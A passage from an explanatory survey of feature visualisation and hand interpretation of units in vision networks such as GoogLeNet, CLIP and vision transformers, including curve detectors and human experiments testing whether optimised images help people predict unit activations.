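where R(x) measures the fault and λ sets how much it counts. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) brought activation maximisation to convolutional classifiers with a penalty on extreme pixel values. Other researchers penalised total variation, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurred the image slightly at every step. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such measures and obtained clearer pictures. The drawback is that real edges are also differences between neighbouring pixels, so the penalty removes them along with the noise. For a unit that detects fine stripes or fur, it suppresses the very thing the picture should show.

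Another remedy is to shift, rotate or resize the image at random before each step. Speckle that depends on the exact pixel grid loses its effect when it moves by one pixel, whereas a dog's ear still looks like an ear. Patterns that survive these changes therefore build up over many steps. The changes also lower the activation, so a legible optimised image can be far from the strongest stimulus. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that removing the random changes from the 2017 method on one vision transformer raised the class score from 3.22 to 12.4 but made the images less like photographs.

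The main technical advance of *Feature Visualization* was to adjust the waves that make up an image instead of adjusting its pixels directly. Any image is a sum of waves, some broad and some fine, and the Fourier transform converts between waves and pixels. The computer converts the adjusted waves back into pixels at every step. In photographs, broad waves are much stronger than fine ones, so the method rescales them all to equal strength. The search then changes large areas together instead of pixel by pixel. The red, green and blue values of a photograph also tend to rise and fall together. Olah and his co-authors measured this correlation in the training images and switched to colour coordinates that remove it.

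Rewriting the image this way changes the path the search takes, and so which local peak it reaches, but it doesn't exclude any images or change which one is best. The method's inventors could not determine whether it only speeds up the search or also favours smooth images. They found that the images kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so the search hadn't reached a peak when they stopped it.

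### Letting another network paint

Penalties mostly correct local faults, so a class image for "bell pepper" made this way may show several scattered pieces of pepper. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the classifier may have learned only the shiny green skin, or it may be easier for the search to add more skin than to assemble a whole pepper.

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) instead searches the inputs of an image generator, a second network that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture. The gradient passes back from the unit through the picture to the code, and only the code changes. The results have natural colours and coherent objects. But if a whole pepper appears, it may be whole because of the generator, so we can't tell from the picture what the classifier learned. The images also lack variety, according to Nguyen and colleagues,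 and resemble the nine photographs that excite the unit most.

*DEXTER* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion and adjusts a text prompt until the resulting picture excites the chosen neurons. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects that converting an image into a prompt loses information, more so for units inside the network than for its class outputs. It also argues that hand-made penalties bring in outside bias, and proposes a method, EnergyDPS, to avoid both problems.

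### Asking for several different images

The computer can find more than one answer by optimising several images together and penalising similarity between them, as for the dog-fur channel. For the squared unit, this penalty pushes one input towards (0.6, 0.8) and the other towards (−0.6, −0.8).

*Feature Visualization* measures resemblance by texture instead of comparing pixels. For each image it computes a table whose entry for channels i and j is

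Gᵢⱼ = sum over all positions of (activation of i × activation of j)

which is large when the two channels are active in the same places. The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between the tables of each pair of images, added up over all pairs. For unit 9 of GoogLeNet's layer mixed5a, a single run gave one picture, and the diversity term revealed several types of ball.

Because the term pushes the images to differ, it can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. The images also may not separate natural categories, such as footballs and golf balls. Nguyen and colleagues observe that someone must also decide how different the images should be and how to measure the difference. An earlier approach sorted training photographs into groups and started one search from the average of each group. This separates the images more naturally but makes the result depend on the dataset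 again.

### Deeper networks and vision transformers

The 2017 method worked well on GoogLeNet but often fails on newer networks. Fel and colleagues optimised an image for each of a vision transformer's 1,000 ImageNet categories and compared the average strength of each wave in these images with that in real photographs. The fine waves were far stronger in the optimised images. Adding more random shifts and rotations didn't help.

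Their solution, magnitude-constrained optimisation or MACO, treats each wave as having a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which is its position. The image is

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

where F⁻¹ converts waves into pixels. The method fixes r at its average over ImageNet and lets the search change only φ. The image can't fill up with fine speckle, because the fine waves never become stronger than they are in an average photograph. Phase is the part to leave free because people recognise objects mainly by phase. No penalty weight is needed, and two kinds of random change, cropping and added noise, are enough.

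Fel and colleagues showed the resulting class images to six other classifiers. When the images were made with ResNet50V2, a revised version of ResNet-50, these classifiers chose the intended category 82% to 97% of the time, compared with 20% to 64% for the 2017 method. When the images were made with a vision transformer, the range was 48% to 84%, compared with 25% to 62% for the 2017 method. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint is also a limitation, because an image that shows what a unit responds to, including a spurious cue, may need a spectrum unlike that of natural photographs.

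In a vision transformer, what counts as a unit is also less obvious. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, treated one position in each patch's list of numbers, summed over all patches, as the counterpart of a channel. This produced only noise in the attention layers, which pass information between patches, but worked in the feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately and expand its list from 768 numbers to 3,072. Their explanation is that too many concepts share the 768 numbers for any one number to have a clear meaning, which resembles the superposition hypothesis. They applied the method to 38 models and paired each optimised image with the photographs that excited the unit most. For one unit, the optimised image suggested gravel. The photograph that excited it most showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the unit responded to the pebbles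 but not the lizard.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) used the same Fourier-based procedure for three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The transformer's class images were more abstract and diffuse, which Zhu and Cangelosi attribute to how it combines information from the whole image. The procedure may be the cause instead, since Fel and colleagues had found that the 2017 Fourier method allows too much fine detail on networks like the transformer.

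*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) produced recognisable objects from even larger vision transformers by matching the distribution of activations in earlier layers to that of reference photographs, instead of maximising the activation. The references are either photographs from the chosen category or patches that strongly excite the chosen unit. Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three positions in the new image, and 2, 9 and 4 in a reference. The method pairs the values by rank, so 5 should become 9, 1 should become 2 and 3 should become 4. An image tiled with eyes would have too many high values to match any photograph, so the repetition disappears. For units inside the network, the method also weights each activation by its estimated influence on the unit, to keep out things like the grass behind an animal.

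Görgün and colleagues then asked CLIP to name the category of each class image:

| Network | Real photographs | VITAL | MACO | 2017 Fourier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.1% | 66.6% | 12.9% | 6.7% |
| ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer | 64.8% | 68.2% | 3.9% | 1.7% |

These scores measure whether the images are recognisable, and a method that copied a reference photograph would score equally well. They also apply only to class outputs, where the right answer is known in advance. MACO does much worse here than in the tests by Fel and colleagues, who used different judges, a different version of ResNet and larger images.

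Recent work also optimises images for sparse autoencoder features. *SALVE* (2025) penalises large pixel values and total variation, and applies random transformations. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the idea inside Stable Diffusion. In the early layers, a simple version of the method with five random starts produced images much like those from convolutional classifiers. Stable Diffusion works in many time steps, so the method also requires choosing a time step. For one feature, the strongest image came from a step at which the feature was less often active.

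### Causes and companions

*Feature Visualization* argues that the main reason to optimise images, even when a dataset of photographs is already available, is to separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. Suppose the photograph that most activates a unit shows a bird on a branch, and either might be the cause. An optimised image starts as noise, with neither in it, and the search changes pixels only in ways that raise the activation. If branches have no effect on the unit, the search will not tend to produce one.

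The argument is sound for the bare five-step algorithm, though "cause" here means a cause within the network. If training taught a bird unit to respond to branches too, a branch belongs in the image. But the bare algorithm produces noise, and the methods used to fix this let things other than the unit shape the image. A generator trained on photographs may add a branch because birds in photographs often sit on one. VITAL takes its targets from photographs that contain the branch and relies on its influence weights to remove it. Stronger constraints make the images more like those the network receives in use, but also let in more misleading correlations.

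The remedies also remove real causes of the unit's response, such as the speckle, which researchers suppress because people can't read it. An essay from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems argues that researchers have kept whichever changes to the method made the pictures more intelligible to them, so intelligible pictures are poor evidence that the units themselves are intelligible. The essay compares this to exploratory analysis in psychology, which can suggest a hypothesis but can't test one. So if an optimised image shows a bird without a branch, that is a good reason to try the unit on birds in flight and on bare branches. Experiments with volunteers are needed to find out whether people can predict a unit's behaviour from such images.

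### Settings for each network

Researchers have to choose the objective, the step size, the number of steps, the random changes and any penalties, and choices that suit one network may fail on another. For GoogLeNet, *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps. Each step padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Fel and colleagues used 256 steps, with crops that covered a quarter of the image on average. Zhu and Cangelosi used 1,000 steps for all their networks.

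The choices may also reflect how the images ought to look. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) includes a penalty on pixel values to promote dark backgrounds. A dark background in one of its optimised images is therefore not evidence that the feature responds to darkness.

If a backward pass takes about as long as a forward pass, making one image in 2,560 steps takes as long as running roughly 5,000 photographs through the network. Searching ImageNet means running 1.3 million photographs, but one search serves all units, so it is faster for more than about 250 units. Görgün and colleagues report 23 to 28 seconds per image for MACO, about 40 seconds for a class image with their own method, and two to three minutes for a unit inside the network.

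A network with random weights provides a check on the settings, because it has learned nothing and any structure in its optimised images must come from the method or the architecture. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) applied the technique of Ghiasi and colleagues to several large vision models and to a network with random weights, and concluded from the comparison that the patterns in the trained models came from learning.

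## Reading neurons by hand from their strongest images

Photographs from a dataset are already natural, so they do not need the corrections that optimised images do. Researchers still have to choose how to select them. A channel in GoogLeNet's layer mixed3a produces 784 activations for each photograph, one for each position on a 28 by 28 grid, so a search of ImageNet yields about a billion activations for that channel. Researchers usually rank the photographs by the highest activation in each and note where it occurred.

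They then crop each photograph to the unit's receptive field at that position. In mixed3a the fields are 27 to 59 pixels wide, so a crop may show some feathers but no bird. Deeper in the network, the field covers most of the picture, so cropping removes little. Researchers can instead enlarge the channel's grid of activations to the size of the photograph and darken it where the activation was low.

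The person reading the crops puts them side by side, guesses what they share, and looks for one that doesn't fit. If there is one, the guess has to change. Most readers also compare the crops with an optimised image.

### Looking below the top

Many of the photographs that most strongly activate unit 379 of layer mixed3b show clocks. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) warn in *Curve Detectors* that a reader might therefore mistake the unit for a clock detector, when it responds to curves such as a clock's rim.

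The 60 photographs that activate a unit most strongly are also a very small sample, about one in 20,000 of those in ImageNet. Unit 379 is active in 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and the number of cases falls exponentially as the activation rises. If a unit also responded moderately to a second kind of image, the top 60 might not include any examples of it.

To remedy this, researchers divide the unit's whole range of activations into equal intervals and draw the same number of images at random from each. They include images that give the unit a negative total, before the network replaces it with zero, because these show what suppresses the unit. A person then sorts the images into categories without seeing the activations. Researchers use the results to estimate what share of the images at each activation level belongs to each category. The computer may have to search millions of images to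 fill the highest and lowest intervals, but the person sees only a few hundred.

This procedure shows whether a strong activation reliably means a curve, but not how many curves the unit misses. Suppose 100 photographs fall in the highest interval, 95 of them with curves, and a million fall in the interval around zero, 1% of them with curves. The unit would look reliable at the top of the range even though it had missed the curves in 10,000 photographs.

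### Ten curve detectors

Cammarata and colleagues expected to study the ten curve detectors in mixed3b for a week, but the work took months. They wanted to show that curves themselves excite these units, that many kinds of curve do so, that nothing unrelated does, and that the ten units together cover every angle. No single experiment could establish all four claims.

Optimised images for these units always showed curves, even when the optimisation also rewarded variety. They also showed short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Wheel spokes and the marks around clock faces are possible explanations, but Cammarata and colleagues did not clearly favour any one.

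The photographs examined for unit 379 also covered its whole range of responses. The strongest activations came from curves that resembled the optimised image, and weak activations came from curves that were too flat or at a slightly wrong angle. Totals near zero mostly came from straight lines or images without arcs. The most negative totals came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the angle that activates the unit most.

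They used attribution to find out what in a photograph had activated the unit. Apart from one intermediate step, the unit's total is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, so multiplying each activation by its weight gives that channel's contribution. They then optimised images for this mixture of channels. The images showed curves, which is good evidence against the clock description.

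Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves at an opposing angle, and unrelated images. His labels matched the activations well, but the unit was active for many photographs that he had not labelled as curves or imperfect curves. The attribution pictures showed faint curves in many of these. Cammarata had looked at so many curves that he was seeing after-images and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was real. The article suggests that in these cases the unit detects curves better than a person. That may be true, but the second look was not blind. Many of the channels that feed the unit also detect lines and small curves, so a picture made from their contributions would probably contain some curves anyway.

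How much these disagreements matter depends on how one counts. Most photographs that activate the unit do so weakly, and few of those contain a clear curve. Cammarata and colleagues therefore also weighted each case by its activation. If a unit has an activation of 1 for each of 900 photographs without curves and 100 for each of 10 photographs with them, curves make up only 1% of the cases but 53% of the total activation. For unit 379, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total activation. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that wrongly activate the unit.

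Two further experiments changed the images systematically. In one, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one of the ten units. As that unit's activation fell, the activation of the unit for the next angle rose. Other units, which respond to curves at two angles, partly filled the gaps that remained between the angles. Liv Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders to these early layers and found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help represent interpretable features.

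In the other experiment, they drew curves and varied the angle and the curvature. The best drawings raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and colour made little difference. To check whether any shape with the right orientation would do, they also drew pairs of straight lines that met at an angle. These had a weaker effect, which grew as the corner became rounder. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the description "responds to curves at this angle" predicts the response only roughly.

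The remaining evidence comes from the weights. Olah and colleagues found that channels in the previous layer that detect small curves at a similar angle connect to the curve detectors through positive weights arranged along an arc, while those for opposing angles connect through negative weights. In the next layer, units for circles and spirals take input from the curve detectors. The most demanding test was to build the detectors from scratch. For *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), the researchers set the weights of a small network by hand, and its responses to drawn curves approximated those of the real units over a range of radii and angles. A mistaken account of how the units work would be unlikely to pass this test. The units could still respond to a rare second kind of stimulus, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge, and they do not know what many of the smaller weights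 do.

Curves suit this kind of study because they are easy to draw. Olah and colleagues suggest testing a dog-head unit with a three-dimensional model of a dog, but they concede that such tests take much more effort for abstract units. Drawings can also mislead. Unit 406 of mixed4a seemed from drawings to detect upward curves, with puzzling responses at two other angles, but photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

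### A feature without a word

Researchers found 15 units in layer mixed3a whose strongest photographs, unlike those of curve detectors, had no obvious name in common. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) lists some of the image crops for one of them, unit 136. They show the lattice of a microphone, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head and the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick, each against a blurred background.

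These three crops and the others for the same unit all have fine detail on one side and a smooth or coarse pattern on the other. Spatial frequency is therefore high on one side and low on the other, and the researchers named the units after this contrast. "Sharp object in front of a blurred background" would describe these three crops but not all the others, which include the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, and the text of a watermark. "Boundary detector" would also be wrong, because the units can respond to a change in frequency where no object ends.

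To test the new description, Schubert and colleagues drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, and varied the angle and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the 15 units covered the full circle. The weights were consistent with this. Each unit combines the same two groups of channels from the previous layer, one that detects fine textures and one that detects coarse ones, in a different spatial arrangement.

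The weights to the next layer also suggest why training produced such units. Of the 20 units in that layer most strongly connected to them, eight help to detect boundaries, usually regardless of which side has the fine detail. A change in sharpness is a useful sign that one object has ended, especially when the background is out of focus. Similar units appear in three other convolutional networks, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers.

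Photographers call the look of an out-of-focus area bokeh, but they have no word for the contrast between sharp and blurred areas. Entezari and Bair (2019) had already described "blur-contrast boundary units", which seem to be much the same thing, and predicted that the visual cortex might contain them. So two groups each had to invent a name, and someone who searched for one would miss the other. AZoLifeSciences' *Newly Discovered Neurons Respond to Complex Spatial Frequencies* (2026) reports biological neurons whose receptive fields have two parts tuned to different frequencies. The resemblance is only partial, because one part responds to textures and the other only to precisely arranged patterns, such as the nose and mouth of a face.

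### Units for people and places

CLIP's units were hard to read for a different reason, because the images that excite one unit may look nothing alike. While looking through top-activating images, Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found a unit that responds to spiders, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man in photographs and drawings, and to the written word "spider". In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) call such units multimodal and compare them to neurons in the human brain that respond to a particular famous person's face, to drawings of that person and to their printed name.

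"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" studied the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-based version of CLIP. For each unit, the researchers looked at optimised images, top-activating images and the English words that excited it most when shown as pictures. They judged 76% of a sample of 50 units interpretable, 18% polysemantic but with interpretable parts, and 6% uninterpretable so far. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable units could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 88%. The researchers also relied on their own judgement that a unit made sense, which is a weaker standard than the tests on the curve detectors.

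Goh and colleagues sampled the whole range of activations for a few units. Cammarata again sorted the images, more than 1,500 in all, including about 650 for a unit that responds to Donald Trump. Over 90% of the images that activated this unit above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, while photographs of close associates such as Mike Pence activated it less. Goh and colleagues also searched the web for photographs of public figures and measured the unit's activation for each, which shows how it responds to people who are rare in the dataset.

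A unit for East Africa shows why medium activations matter. Among more than 400 images, those with the strongest activations mostly showed flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are far more common, seemed to depend mostly on the ethnicity of the people in the picture. A reader who saw only the strongest images would have described a unit for national symbols and missed what it most often responds to. Goh and colleagues suggest this is because faces appear in many photographs but are weaker evidence of a region than flags, which are rare.

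Reading units one by one cannot find everything a network represents. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers could not find a San Francisco unit. They suspected that the network represents the city as a direction or in some more complicated way.

### A picture for every unit

In April 2020, OpenAI launched Microscope, a website with pictures for every unit in the significant layers of eight or nine well-known vision networks (OpenAI's announcement gives both numbers). For each unit, the site showed optimised images, photographs that strongly activated the unit, and plots of its responses to families of artificial images (InfoQ, 2020). The appendix to *Feature Visualization* had already shown optimised images for all the units in nine layers of GoogLeNet. OpenAI added a CLIP network to the site in 2021.

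Making the pictures can take hundreds of hours of graphics processor time, and Microscope spared other researchers that work. It also cut the wait for a unit's pictures from minutes to seconds, which OpenAI says helped its team discover the high-low frequency detectors. Each unit had its own web address, so if someone claimed that a unit detected cars by combining a wheel detector and a window detector, anyone could look at all three.

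Readers of the site had to work out for themselves what the pictures had in common and test their answer. An earlier Google post, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), had recommended attaching a picture to each unit, so that "neuron 538 fired" would become "the floppy ear detector fired". But someone still has to look at the picture and come up with the name "floppy ear detector".

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts all 1,056 units in the network's first five layers into families by hand. It grew out of Chris Olah's project to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in the network. A few units received whole articles, but many others received only a few minutes of attention. The paper describes some of the families as mere conveniences. Many units in the layer mixed3b were particularly hard to describe, such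 as those that seem to be partway to detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things.

### Thousands of features in vision transformers

More recently, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied hand reading to 6,600 sparse autoencoder features, 200 from each layer examined in three networks. The networks were one trained on labelled photographs, CLIP's image network, and DINOv2, which was trained without labels. The researchers themselves annotated the features, grouped similar ones, and repeatedly checked one another's interpretations.

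Most earlier studies of such features showed the reader whole photographs. This study also marked the patch with the highest activation and gave the category with the highest activation, which made the features much easier to interpret. Features in the early layers had seemed meaningless but made sense when viewed patch by patch. One responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lies entirely inside one patch. A reader who saw only whole photographs would have little chance of noticing this.

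The researchers also compared features with ordinary neurons. For each layer they mixed 640 examples of both kinds and rated each as interpretable, perhaps interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing whether it was a feature or a neuron. Sixteen people from outside the field also rated examples, in case the researchers were biased. Both groups found the features clearly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer. The middle layers scored lower than the early and late ones. Some middle-layer features responded to things like the gap between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene, which took readers considerable effort to recognise.

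A high rating means that a reader could think of an explanation, which may still be wrong. The researchers tested some explanations more directly. They found curve detectors in the transformer's second layer, measured their responses at different angles, and showed that together they covered the full circle of angles, as in GoogLeNet. Most of the 6,600 annotations had no such test. The researchers acknowledge that hand annotation is subjective and will miss some subtle concepts, and they hope others will use their annotations to develop and evaluate automatic methods.

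### Noticing what nobody asked about

The main advantage of human readers is that they can notice things they weren't looking for. A program that chooses from a fixed list of concepts cannot propose one that isn't on the list. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* mentions a unit whose best match on such a list was "cat", although it appears to detect whiskers pointing left. Such a program could not have identified the high-low frequency detectors either, since nobody had thought to put them on a list.

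A reader can also take up a new question partway through. While sorting images for the Trump unit, Goh and colleagues were surprised that images about black and gay rights consistently had strongly negative totals. There were only four such images, so they tested the first ten image search results for each of the two subjects, without checking the activations first. These images also had negative totals.

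After learning that CLIP's units respond to writing, the team looked through them by hand for text that might mislead a classifier built on CLIP. Writing "trash" across photographs, which changed less than 8% of the pixels, made the classifier label 95% of them as waste containers. Writing "meow" made it label 47% as Siamese cats. The team also searched automatically through short category names and found other words that worked, such as "pizza", but this search could not have found "meow", which is not a category name.

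The usual objection is that this method is too qualitative to count as science. Olah and colleagues reply that the discovery of cells was qualitative too, and that claims about a unit can be tested, for instance by predicting the effect of editing the weights. The reply is fair for the curve detectors, which were later tested in such ways. It is weaker for their broader belief that most neurons can be understood, because that belief rests on an impression they formed over thousands of hours of studying neurons, which other people cannot check in the same way.

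Readers are also limited by what they know. CLIP has three units for different parts of Africa. An optimised image for one of them contained the word "Imbewu", which the researchers had to look up; it is the title of a South African television drama. They suspected that the three units differed in interesting ways beyond flags and country names, but wrote that they lacked the cultural knowledge to appreciate the differences.

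## Experiments on what people learn from the images

Someone who studies a unit's pictures can feel sure of what they mean and still be wrong. Asking for a prediction lets other people check that person's understanding. If the pictures show what excites the unit, the person should be able to say which of two new images will excite it more. Since 2020, researchers have tested this with psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures perception by having people make many small choices under controlled conditions.

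### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes the first such test on units inside a network, in this case channels of GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine reference images that excited a channel very strongly on one side of the screen, and nine that produced its lowest total activation on the other. Between them were two new photographs, one from each extreme, and participants clicked on the one that seemed likely to excite the channel. Guessing would give the right answer half the time.

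The references were either photographs from ImageNet or optimised images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. A control condition had no references. Participants had unlimited time and learned the right answer after each trial. Borowski and colleagues made the task easy on purpose, to find out the most that people could learn from the references.

Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. They chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with optimised images. Without references, their accuracy was close to 50%. The optimised images helped, but people made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with photographs. They also took about 3.7 seconds longer to reach a correct answer and were less likely to be very confident in it. The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline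 and did not expect them to help more than the optimised images.

The second experiment had 23 participants, of whom ten knew the technology and 13 did not. The two groups did not differ significantly. This time the researchers varied the number of references and whether the weak ones appeared at all. Photographs did better than optimised images in all four arrangements. A year later, largely the same team repeated the original comparison online with 260 crowd workers, as Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) report in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

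| Participants | References on screen | Correct with photographs | Correct with optimised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, in a laboratory | 9 strong, 9 weak | 92% | 82% |
| 23, in a laboratory | 9 strong, 9 weak | 91% | 72% |
| 23, in a laboratory | 1 strong | 73% | 65% |
| 260, online | 9 strong, 9 weak | 84% | 65% |

The best-known score for optimised images, 82%, is the highest of three measurements that used the same layout. The other two were 10 and 17 points lower. The score for photographs never fell below 84%.

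Critics had suspected that published optimised images look clear because researchers pick the best ones. Nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment were hand-picked for being easy to interpret, and people did only slightly better on them than on channels chosen at random. The difference was not significant, though an experiment with nine such channels and ten participants could easily miss a moderate difference.

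Participants also rated how well the optimised images for three channels explained photographs that excited the same channels, on a scale from −100 to +100. The ratings varied widely and averaged near zero, even though these channels too were among the easy ones. Some people found the images exhausting to interpret. Four said that their first gut feeling was more reliable, and Borowski and colleagues were themselves often surprised that participants had found the right answer. People can evidently choose correctly without being able to say what the references have in common, so a high score does not mean that they could have written a good description.

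### Photographs tested with photographs

The test images were photographs, which may have given photographs an unfair advantage as references, since the test and reference photographs came from the same dataset and the same end of the channel's range. Borowski and colleagues raise this objection and reply that natural images are the right test because people want explanations of how a network behaves on them. They add that supporters of optimised images see it as an advantage that these don't have to look natural, since this is supposed to show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. In the experiment, any such precision did not help people predict the response to a photograph.

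The reply answers the practical question of which pictures to give someone who wants to predict a unit's response to ordinary photographs, but not what people learned from those pictures. The photographs that most excite the dog-fur channel nearly all show dogs, so the test photograph that excites it will probably show a dog and the other one probably won't. A participant who mistakenly thinks the channel detects dog heads, or pets in general, will still choose correctly. An optimised image of fur without a dog helps less with this choice, although it is closer to what excites the channel. Participants can do as well by knowing what usually accompanies the cause as by knowing the cause itself, and telling these two apart was the main reason *Feature Visualization* gave for optimising images.

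### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues therefore tested whether people understood what causes a unit to activate. They showed participants the same photograph twice, each time with a square covering a different part of it, and asked which version would activate the unit more. They had used a computer to try every position for the square and select the two that left the activation lowest and highest. Because both versions show the same scene, participants have to know which part of it matters to the unit, and recognising the kind of scene doesn't help.

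The experiment covered 18 channels of GoogLeNet. Of the 323 crowd workers who took part, the analysis used 50 for each of five conditions. One group saw nine optimised images as references, another saw nine top-activating photographs, and a third saw a mixture of the two. A fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that most affected the channel, which made the answer almost obvious. The last group saw no references.

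People shown optimised images chose correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 66% to 67% for those shown the other three kinds of reference and 60% for those shown none. Only the group without references differed significantly from the rest. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain these results, because two of the researchers did the whole task and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the workers.

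People without references did better than chance because some parts of a photograph are more likely to matter than others, whatever the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated how often some simple rules would give the right answer. Choosing the version whose square hides the more uniform patch, such as blue sky, is right 63% of the time. Choosing the version that leaves the main object visible is also right 63% of the time, averaged over three researchers who each judged what the main object was. A majority vote of the three would have been right about 70% of the time, more than any group of workers, although a vote has an advantage over individuals. People thus learned only a little more from the references than they could have guessed from the photograph alone.

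Performance varied widely between channels. People did well on one that apparently responds to a yellow and black pattern, but they were at or just above chance on most channels and clearly below it on one. They also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation, so some trials were hard because the unit itself responded almost equally to both versions. Workers who saw optimised images agreed with one another relatively little, perhaps because people are less used to interpreting such images.

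These results count against the claim that optimised images give people a special understanding of causes. If an optimised image shows a bird without its usual branch, people who saw it should have known which square to avoid. Optimised images might still help people make finer distinctions, such as telling a dog's eyes from the surrounding fur. This experiment could not have detected that, because each square was 90 pixels wide and covered about 16% of the picture, enough to hide the eyes and fur together.

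The optimised images also came from the 2017 method. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar occlusion test with 174 participants that included images made with MACO, the method that fixes the strength of each wave. Both the kind of visualisation and the network significantly affected how often people chose correctly. All the units were category outputs, so the result may not apply to channels inside a network. Görgün and colleagues cite a user study as evidence that their distribution-matching images are easier to understand than earlier ones.

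### Nine networks

There were reasons to hope that networks developed after GoogLeNet (2014) would be easier to understand. A larger network has more units, so fewer of them should have to carry several meanings. Networks trained on more images also make decisions more like people's, so they might rely on features people recognise. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether later networks are easier to understand in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*.

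The study used the task, with two new photographs and 18 references, to test 767 units from nine networks. The smallest was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network with 89 million. Some networks had learned from about a million ImageNet photographs and others from 400 million captioned images. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. Thirty people judged each unit with each kind of reference.

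Neither larger networks nor larger datasets made units easier to understand. With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. People did worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer trained on ImageNet than on GoogLeNet. The networks' accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs varied much more, from about 60% to 85%, and was unrelated to how well people did with photographs. With optimised images, people tended to do worse on the more accurate networks. The researchers planned the experiment to detect differences of 10 percentage points, which they considered the smallest of practical importance, so it could have missed smaller ones.

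Photographs beat optimised images in all seven networks where the researchers compared them. They left out the two vision transformers because they distrusted Ghiasi and colleagues' method for such networks. One step adds large-scale noise to the image, and they considered this little better than a random search. When they reduced or removed the noise, the images became unintelligible.

For the other networks, a program adjusted the diversity term separately for each unit, using the strongest setting at which the optimised images still excited the unit at least as much as any photograph in the dataset. Weak activation therefore does not explain why the optimised images did worse.

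People did significantly better with optimised images for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary ResNet-50, and better than for every other network except GoogLeNet. This fits the idea that plain optimisation relies on tiny changes that people cannot interpret, since this kind of training makes a network less sensitive to them. Even for this network, photographs helped much more than optimised images.

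Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. More confident answers were more often right for almost all the networks when participants saw photographs, but for at most two networks when they saw optimised images. A person's confidence in their interpretation of an optimised image is therefore little evidence that it is correct.

### Photographs that excite the unit a little less

In these experiments, the two test photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's activation range. To test how much people's success depended on this, Zimmermann and colleagues made the 2023 task harder for two networks, ResNet-50 and CLIP's version of it. They kept the same reference images, but took one test photograph from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation and the other from the matching point at the weak end.

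The first of these steps uses a photograph at the 99th percentile, which excites the unit more than 99% of photographs do, and a counterpart that is among the weakest. ImageNet is so large that about 13,000 photographs excite the unit even more. At this step, people's performance fell sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were optimised images. The researchers did not test optimised images at the harder levels. With photographs, people did worse again on almost every unit as the task became harder, and units that were easy in the original task did not reliably stay easy.

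The harder task would be unfair if a unit responded to one kind of image at the very top of its range and to another kind below it, because the reference images would not show participants what they needed to know. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for this in the activations of 15 units. Each unit's activations had a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of very strong responses, so the researchers concluded that the easy and hard photographs belonged to the same range of behaviour.

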